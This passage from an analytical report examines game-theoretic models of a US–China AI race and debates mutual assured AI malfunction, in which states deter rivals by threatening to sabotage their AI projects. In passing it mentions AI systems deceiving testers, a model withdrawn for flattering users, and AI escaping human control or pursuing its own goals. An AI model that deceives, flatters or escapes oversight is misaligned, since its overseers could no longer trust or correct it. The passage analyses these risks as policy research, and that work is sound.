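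More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent chance in the first row rises to 67 percent. This matters because several American companies are racing one another as well as China. A seven-month American lead over China gives an American company little time to be careful if another American company is one month behind.

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) instead varies a race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance wins it. Decisiveness is different from the value of winning. The paper finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

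Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that public information is, on balance, safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Armstrong and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about public information largely because their model assumes the most decisive kind of race. Whether publishing test results would calm an AI race therefore depends on whether a slightly better model would be enough to win it.

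Overestimating a rival can also lead a state to take unnecessary risks. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the American atomic program. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Other physicists later found flaws in his calculation, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

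### The frustrated follower

Closing the gap can raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the states are and how capable the follower is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a longer race in which states learn over time how to make a technology safer. Each state can use a risky version now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower uses the risky version only if it catches up, so closing the gap raises the danger. If the states are bitter rivals and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on the risky version while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

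Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and a runner who is level with the leader has a fair chance of winning without cheating. A runner slightly behind the leader may see cutting across the course as the only way to win.

This model differs from *Racing to the Precipice* mainly in the value of waiting. In the earlier model, teams choose their safety levels once, so the leader has to match the risks a close rival is willing to take. In the later model, a state that is level with its rival can keep learning and still hope to win. If both states expect a breakthrough within weeks, the earlier model is probably the better guide, because there is little time to learn. A tie several years before the breakthrough could be much calmer.

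In both models, a follower with no real chance of winning has little reason to cut corners. But neither model includes the option of attacking the leader, and a wide lead is most dangerous when the follower has that option. The models also show only what rational teams would do under given assumptions, not how governments have behaved.

### When both sides could lose everything

Many people describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out for RAND when this description is right. Two countries choose between careful and rushed development. The first to build AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either rushes. If only one rushes, the careful country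 still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that rushes. The left side is then 20.

| Choices | Payoffs if rushing costs each country 10 | Payoffs if rushing costs each country 30 |
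|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One rushes | 70 for the one that rushes, 30 for the other | 50 for the one that rushes, 10 for the other |
| Both rush | 50 each | 30 each |

At a cost of 10, rushing is always better. At 30, a country should be careful if it expects the other to be careful, and rush if it expects the other to rush. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the main obstacle to both countries being careful is distrust. If second place became worthless, as with a decisive prize, the cost below which rushing is always better would rise from 20 to 25. Two countries facing a cost of 22 would then be in a prisoner's dilemma instead of a coordination game.

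The model assumes that the expected harm is the same whether one country rushes or both do, so a country whose rival is already rushing loses no safety by joining in. If a second rushed project added more than 20 to each country's expected harm, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival rushed. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the countries' choices.

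They also considered a race in which AGI might arrive in any year and both countries earn money from AI in the meantime. At a shared cost of 10, a country that expects the other to remain careful gains 10 by rushing if AGI arrives that year. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a year, careful development has to earn about 1.1 more per year than rushing does to offset that gain. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when the countries expect AGI sooner.

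*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later set of RAND models, is more pessimistic. In the simplest version, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes competition worse. The conditions for cooperation appear only when the models include risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

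### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that people use to justify a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if both are true, the dangers of a race outweigh the benefits of winning it, for three reasons.

A rival that understood what it was about to lose might attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of attack. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but this would be difficult because the project would need enormous data centers and huge amounts of energy. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning, but this requires a close race,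 which leaves the United States no time to be careful. Good security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal American models.

The next danger is loss of control. An AI able to defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI is most likely to give a decisive advantage if it improves extremely quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up. Such speed would leave little time to develop better ways to control the AI.

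The third danger would remain even if the AI obeyed its owners. The few people in charge of it would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones. An American project meant to defend democracy could therefore help someone stage a coup, and a hurried, secret project would have little public oversight.

These risks do not have to be very large to matter. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of ruining the winner, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 73 percent. A state that valued mutual restraint at 80 percent of a safe victory would do better to restrain itself if it could trust its rival to do the same. If the combined risk were only 10 percent, the same state would prefer to win.

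Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game in the RAND model. In their illustrative payoffs, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the required chance would rise to 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

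The argument therefore depends on how dangerous it would be to race alone. A state that was far ahead and could move slowly might be less likely to lose control of its AI than one in a close race. If it could also protect its data centers and preserve its democracy, it might gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a state would be the most likely target of an attack, but this is less convincing if the follower expects an attack to lead to nuclear war.

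Fear of a shared disaster does not guarantee restraint either. In another of their examples, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build its own. If an agreement reduced the chance that China would build superintelligence from 20 to 5 percent, holding back would be the better choice.

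Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI by its size. That is doubtful while companies train general models for customers in their largest data centers. The same model might write a customer's software, help develop its successor and be a step toward superintelligence, so a treaty would have to restrict work that companies already sell.

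*Against racing to AGI* adds that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Supporters of racing often assume that the other country will race. If an American race makes a Chinese one more likely, the United States cannot justify its own race by treating China's as a given.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants faced such a choice while advising an American president. They learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilize relations with China. Those more worried about safety leaned toward reaching an understanding with China, even if that meant the United States gave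 up some of its advantage. Advice given in an exercise is weak evidence of what governments would do, but the participants disagreed over the same assumptions on which the models differ.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how quickly to move toward AGI. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments know that AGI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares this with 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers' uncertainty about each other contributed to repeated crises. She argues that moving quickly and openly would shorten the period. She wants countries to reveal enough about their test results and computing power for others to follow their progress, though she does not expect them to publish everything. She also thinks AGI could help governments predict how rivals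 would react in a crisis.

Fearon's work supports part of this argument. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, so they made few concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's plans. An AI developer with a secret breakthrough would have the same problem.

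But better information would not prevent every war. Fearon's commitment problem arises even when both states agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims. Clear evidence that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead could remove China's last reason to delay an attack. In the earlier example, a government would keep the peace if it thought such a lead was 50 percent likely but attack if it became certain. Openness therefore makes war less likely when governments are overestimating a rival's chance of gaining a decisive lead, but more likely when they are underestimating it.

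Brundage thinks speed itself causes most of the danger. He writes that AI companies sometimes used to hold finished models back for months, but that by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Better testing methods explain some of the change, but not why companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors do.

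He expects the same pressure to affect armies. Opposing automated systems could react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone understands it. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop hotlines, inspections and ideas about deterrence, but AI could change the balance before governments build anything similar.

Part of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so even a much faster race would leave companies time to test systems and governments time to prepare. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote fits his forecast better. Shortening a 20-year period of uncertainty to ten might calm both governments, but shortening two years to one would mostly take time away from safety work.

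Speed also makes the openness that Kreps wants harder to achieve. She acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. Companies in a close race have more to lose from revealing how they work, and governments have less time to agree on what to reveal. Her argument is therefore strongest as a case for openness at any speed. Brundage also wants countries to be able to check each other's safety standards.

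### When a wide lead is safer

The best argument for a wide lead is that it lets the leader slow down. A company that discovers its newest model is deceiving its testers has time to find out why if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it might release the model and try to fix it later. The same idea underlies Amodei's view that American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

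However, the leader has to be willing to use the time. In *Racing to the Precipice* the leader always is, because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. A real company could earn more by releasing its model sooner, and a government might want to extend its lead. The leader might also doubt that its lead is real, since a rival could have an unreleased model or steal the leader's best one.

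Extra time also helps only if it makes AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* reports an opposing argument that safety researchers need to study advanced models and could use them as assistants, so slowing all AI development would slow their work. If so, the leader would gain most by saving its lead until it had a very capable model, then pausing to study it. The follower would also have the most reason to attack at that point.

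A wide lead is therefore safer if the chance of losing control of the AI is high, extra time would reduce that chance, and the follower can tolerate losing or cannot attack. It is more dangerous if the follower expects to lose its independence and thinks it could stop the leader without a nuclear war.

### When parity is safer

A different advantage of parity is that neither state is desperate. If two states have equally good AI, each can expect to win about half the time or to share the outcome. In the first example, an expected share of 0.5 made peace much better than a war worth 0.2. Stafford and colleagues add that evenly matched states can wait for safer technology.

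If AI is decisive, though, equal models do not guarantee an equal outcome. One state may discover how to automate most of its research and pull ahead within months. Its rival's expected share of the prize could then fall suddenly from 0.5 to 0.05. Parity would have prevented an attack only while neither side could tell who would win, and it would have left both without spare time for safety.

Parity in AI would be as stable as mutual second-strike capability only if each state could stop the other from turning a sudden breakthrough into domination. Without that protection, parity is safer than a wide gap mainly when the breakthrough is still far off or when small differences in capability do not decide the outcome.

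### Narrowing the gap by sharing

A leader could instead share some of its advantage to give its rival less reason to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something similar when they let rivals make compensating gains after one of them had won territory. In the first example, raising the rival's expected share from 0.05 to 0.25 would make peace better for the rival than war, which it values at 0.2. The leader would keep 0.75. If it went to war, it could expect only 0.4, which is its 60 percent chance of winning minus the 0.2 it would lose by fighting.

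Sharing works only if the leader cannot easily take back what it shares. Like a rising state that agrees to a settlement, a leader that promises to distribute the benefits of superintelligence later cannot commit itself to keeping the promise. Giving the rival a model or a technique now is more reliable, but it also narrows the gap.

*Racing to the Precipice* shows how sharing could backfire. In its model, a leader that is 0.8 ahead when enmity is 1 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the leader gives away half its lead and enmity stays the same, that chance rises to 60 percent. If sharing also halves enmity, the chance stays at 20 percent. Sharing therefore makes the race safer in this model only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

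*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a narrower bargain: the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons get this help and promise not to build any. About 40 countries could build them, but only nine have.

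Stafford and Trager find that when the prize is large and ordinary AI advances are also valuable, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is very close has too good a chance of winning to give up, while the leader has no reason to share anything with a follower too far behind to pose much of a threat.

They also explain why money would work less well than shared knowledge. If the leader paid the follower a little each year, it could stop paying once the follower was too far behind to resume the race, and the follower would foresee this. If the leader paid everything at the start, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to return to the race if the leader breaks the agreement. In their model, the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

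The nuclear example is encouraging but not a close match for an AI race between the United States and China. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and most were not the main rivals of the countries that kept theirs. China would have to accept second place in a technology that might decide its future. Harmless AI is also harder to separate from dangerous AI than a power reactor is from a bomb, because a better method for training a medical model might also help train a military one.

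Sharing ways to prevent accidents would usually narrow the gap less, but Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk if it leads states to use dangerous versions they would otherwise have avoided. Larger improvements reduce the risk. Bitter rivals need a smaller improvement to benefit than friendlier ones do, because they are already willing to use dangerous versions.

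The United States could help China's nuclear deterrent survive without narrowing the AI gap, for example by limiting the use of AI to hunt for submarines. China could then expect to keep its independence even if it lost the AI race, so it would have less reason to attack or to rush. The United States would keep its lead, and so would still have time to work on safety. But China would have to believe that the United States could not quickly abandon the limits.

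## Can threats to sabotage AI projects stabilize the race as nuclear retaliation did?

A state that is about to lose an AI race may be tempted to attack the leader's project. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. If every state expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none would have much reason to make one. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

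### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

A superintelligence project threatens rivals whether its owner keeps or loses control of the AI, so they have a strong reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that promises would not reassure these rivals.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A state that detected one could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the developer a chance to stop. They think today's projects are easy to disrupt because the data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

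The proposal includes measures to make sabotage less likely to start a war. Governments would discuss which projects they considered intolerable, accept inspections, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last for some years, until states had better ways to check on each other.

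### Sabotage compared with retaliation

| | Nuclear retaliation under MAD | Sabotage under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that could give a rival dominance |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the rival gains the advantage |
| How visible the trigger is | Sensors detect launches, and explosions are unmistakable | States depend on spying, inspections and judgments about software |
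| What the threat requires | Weapons that survive the attack | A way to reach and disable the project |
| Chance of recovery | Very little for a destroyed city | Good, since developers can restart training and rebuild data centers |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made MAD effective. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible trigger, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it meets the other three, which require that the ability to retaliate survives, that retaliation works and that states keep control of their weapons.

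Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions are irrelevant because MAIM relies on preemption, as in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state can sabotage a project without first surviving an attack. The risk of sabotage can also deter a developer even if it would never learn who was responsible. But Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to signal that a developer has crossed a line, and an anonymous saboteur cannot easily explain what would make the attacks stop.

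The political scientist Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" (Mazarr). MAD rested on the inability of either side to profit from striking first, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain the difference. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

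(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the attack itself. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a state with a 10 percent chance of success should attack only for a prize worth more than 9,100. At a 90 percent chance, a prize worth 123 is enough. MAD discourages attacks by keeping π low and *D* enormous. By contrast, a threat of sabotage is most believable when the saboteur will probably succeed and has little to fear from the response.

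MAIM avoids the pressure to use vulnerable forces before losing them. A country that loses its data centers still has its missiles and most of its hackers, so neither side has to sabotage first to keep its ability to sabotage. The pressure to act quickly comes from the race instead. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block the sabotage, so the leader has a reason to hurry and the follower has a reason to act early.

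### Where to draw the line

AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that a leader could advance so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond.

The line is less clear than this suggests. If AI did nine-tenths of a laboratory's research almost instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast without being fully autonomous. A rival could therefore be in serious danger before anyone crossed the line.

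David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He thinks waiting until AI systems can do all the research leaves almost no margin for error, because their owner might quickly use them to build a decisive cyberweapon. Watching for the necessary abilities earlier is also difficult, because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

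Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. But a national blackout would be obvious, whereas a government might not know that research in a foreign laboratory had become autonomous.

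Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Other countries could monitor these activities more easily, but restricting them would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could help states enforce earlier limits if a recursion proved too fast.

### What a rival can see

Chips and data centers do not reliably show how close a country is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that better algorithms could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials partly for this reason. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

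False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance. If intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others, they will raise 67 alarms, 49 of them false. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong almost three times out of four.

Inspections could reduce these errors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot make a convincing threat against a project it cannot monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign laboratories anyway, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The point about spying answers part of the objection, since spying could give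 a state enough information to make its first demands. But a false alarm is more dangerous when governments have committed to sabotaging suspicious projects.

Keeping projects visible also makes them easier to steal from. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that people who favor MAIM might oppose the strictest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what a laboratory was doing. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a model could count as mild sabotage because it would narrow the gap. However, the strategy that introduced MAIM also aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, who would benefit from the same weak security.

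### Would sabotage be enough?

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI developers can restore a copy of their model saved before an attack. In simulation exercises he describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace.

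Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic problem in an earlier RAND essay. A developer that gives in to the threat loses its project, just as it would if it raced and the sabotage succeeded. Suppose sole possession of superintelligence is worth 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping it. Racing is still worth 5 on average (0.1 × 100 − 5), while giving up is worth nothing.

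The saboteur in this example has two ways to make the leader better off giving up than racing. It could threaten more than about 6 units of additional damage, but this would turn the threat into punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely to lead to escalation. Or it could offer to stop its own project in return. If slower progress by both countries were worth 40 to the leader, accepting this offer would be far better than racing. Threatening sabotage is therefore more effective when it supports a bargain.

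Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would help even if the developer continued the project. The developer would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods if rivals threatened to attack only the riskiest ones. They add that a state that protected its project heavily and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. This last claim is too strong, because companies also have reason to protect valuable models from ordinary thieves.

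A temporary delay could still change the race. If the United States were seven months ahead and China kept working, a six-month delay to American projects would almost erase the lead. American leaders would then have good reason to think China was trying to win. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to slow down.

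### The risk of escalation

The threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States left open the possibility of using nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

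The milder forms of sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile attacks alone and become dangerously unstable. Better AI could make projects this resistant by helping developers find weaknesses in their own networks.

Covert sabotage poses a distinct danger because the victim may not know about it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a state might enter a confrontation without realizing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

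The threats are also less mutual than the name suggests. Mueller writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If China had the weaker AI program, it could gain from an exchange that destroyed both programs. To deter China, the United States would then have to threaten something China valued more than its data centers, which would raise the stakes.

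Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and they called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This second argument is strong if states would attack threatening projects anyway, because agreed limits and warnings would then make the attacks less chaotic. If states would otherwise hold back, encouraging them to prepare for sabotage creates a new danger.

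### A rough estimate

Delaney divides the prediction behind MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier steps happen. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would restrain the United States (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). The last column shows what the overall probability would be if that row's step were certain.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | Result if certain |
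|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 36% |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | 42% |

The two 60 percent steps affect the total most. Adding ten percentage points to either raises the total by 4.2 points, while adding ten to the step about China's expectation of losing its power raises it by 3.6.

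The American response matters even more than the table shows, because Delaney thinks China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. If the chance that the United States backs down fell to 40 percent, and this reduced the chance of a Chinese attack to 50 percent, the total would drop to 14 percent. If those chances instead rose to 80 and 70 percent, the total would be 39 percent.

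The estimates also imply a 42 percent chance that China delays American AI by at least six months (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. For every three cases in which MAIM worked, China would attack and the United States would carry on in two others. Critics fear those cases most, though not all of them would lead to war. The comparison depends on one researcher's judgments.

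Delaney treats whether MAIM will happen and whether it is desirable as separate questions. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly impossible to control without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but a person who considers nuclear war worse than an unsafe race would want to avoid MAIM, however likely it is.

### Beliefs about AI

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it is actually advancing. A government may attack a harmless project because it wrongly expects a rival's AI to be decisive, or leave a dangerous one alone because it fails to see the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

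This makes it hard to decide what to tell a rival. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might try to make China more worried about a race to superintelligence, because a threat of sabotage requires a government alarmed enough to carry it out. Mueller, like Lalwani, thinks the leading country should not exaggerate AI's military potential. He admits that the American government has limited influence over this, since AI companies attract investment by making bold claims. Mueller's advice seems safer if the rival is not already alarmed, because frightening it could create the danger that MAIM is meant to manage.

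Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. By his account, Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach artificial general intelligence first, then copy the technology and use it more effectively. In that case, sabotaging American projects would damage the research that China hoped to copy.

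### Borrowing from second-strike forces

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and work together against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Each would also gather better intelligence about the other's AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. He considers this preparation the most important part. It includes dispersing and defending AI facilities, protecting power grids and other infrastructure, and practicing how to operate when systems fail.

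The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, neither country would face a single moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. If AI improved suddenly, a promise not to attack would face the commitment problem. Mazarr expects resilience and near-equality in AI to reduce the panic, but near-equality could disappear in a sudden jump. His measures could also conflict, because if both countries hid and dispersed their AI facilities, each would find it harder to learn what the other was doing.

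*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise draws on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The name recalls nuclear forces that could "ride out" a first strike and still retaliate. The paper proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to prevent a disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

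Hiding missiles in submarines lets a country retaliate after an attack without necessarily helping it disarm its enemy. Protecting a data center could keep a country's AI running after an attack, but it could also help the country gain the decisive lead that its rival fears. Schelling's case for survivable weapons therefore applies better to a country's government, power grid and nuclear forces than to its most advanced AI projects.

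This is why supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain exposed, much as the ABM Treaty left cities exposed. But an exposed data center is a more tempting target than an exposed city was, because destroying it might remove the threat that the attacker fears, while destroying a city would not have protected the attacker from retaliation.

Mueller acknowledges that a country cannot both protect its AI as fully as possible and leave it vulnerable in order to reassure a rival. Leaving American AI vulnerable on purpose would also be difficult, because it is spread among many facilities and private companies. He favors measures that protect a country without making it more threatening, such as backup facilities and better ways to identify attackers. Their main drawback is cost, since companies may not want to pay for backups they hope never to need.

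### A survivable position for the state behind

Under MAIM, a state that is behind protects itself by stopping the leader's project. A closer equivalent to second-strike capability would let that state survive even if the leader succeeded. The state would need nuclear forces that the leader's AI could not disable, and command systems isolated from outside networks. Its government, power grid and food supply would have to keep working during severe cyberattacks. It would also need AI good enough to find weaknesses in its defenses and respond to new weapons, though it would not need the world's best model.

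Such a state could be secure while seven months or more behind. The leader might still become much richer, attract the follower's allies and win disputes over interests not worth a nuclear war. A follower that cared mainly about survival might accept this, but one that wanted to remain an equal great power might not.

This kind of security could matter even more to Russia than to China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. A Russian government confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack would have less reason to start such a war. The country leading in AI would also have to believe those forces would survive, or it might try to disarm Russia anyway.

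A survivable position would offer less protection against an AI that escaped human control. The threat to destroy the leader's cities might not deter a system with its own goals. Mazarr's proposal includes work on controlling AI and watching for accidents, but a reckless developer could ignore both. Sabotage might at least delay that developer's project, so MAIM has an advantage on this point over strategies that rely on resilience.
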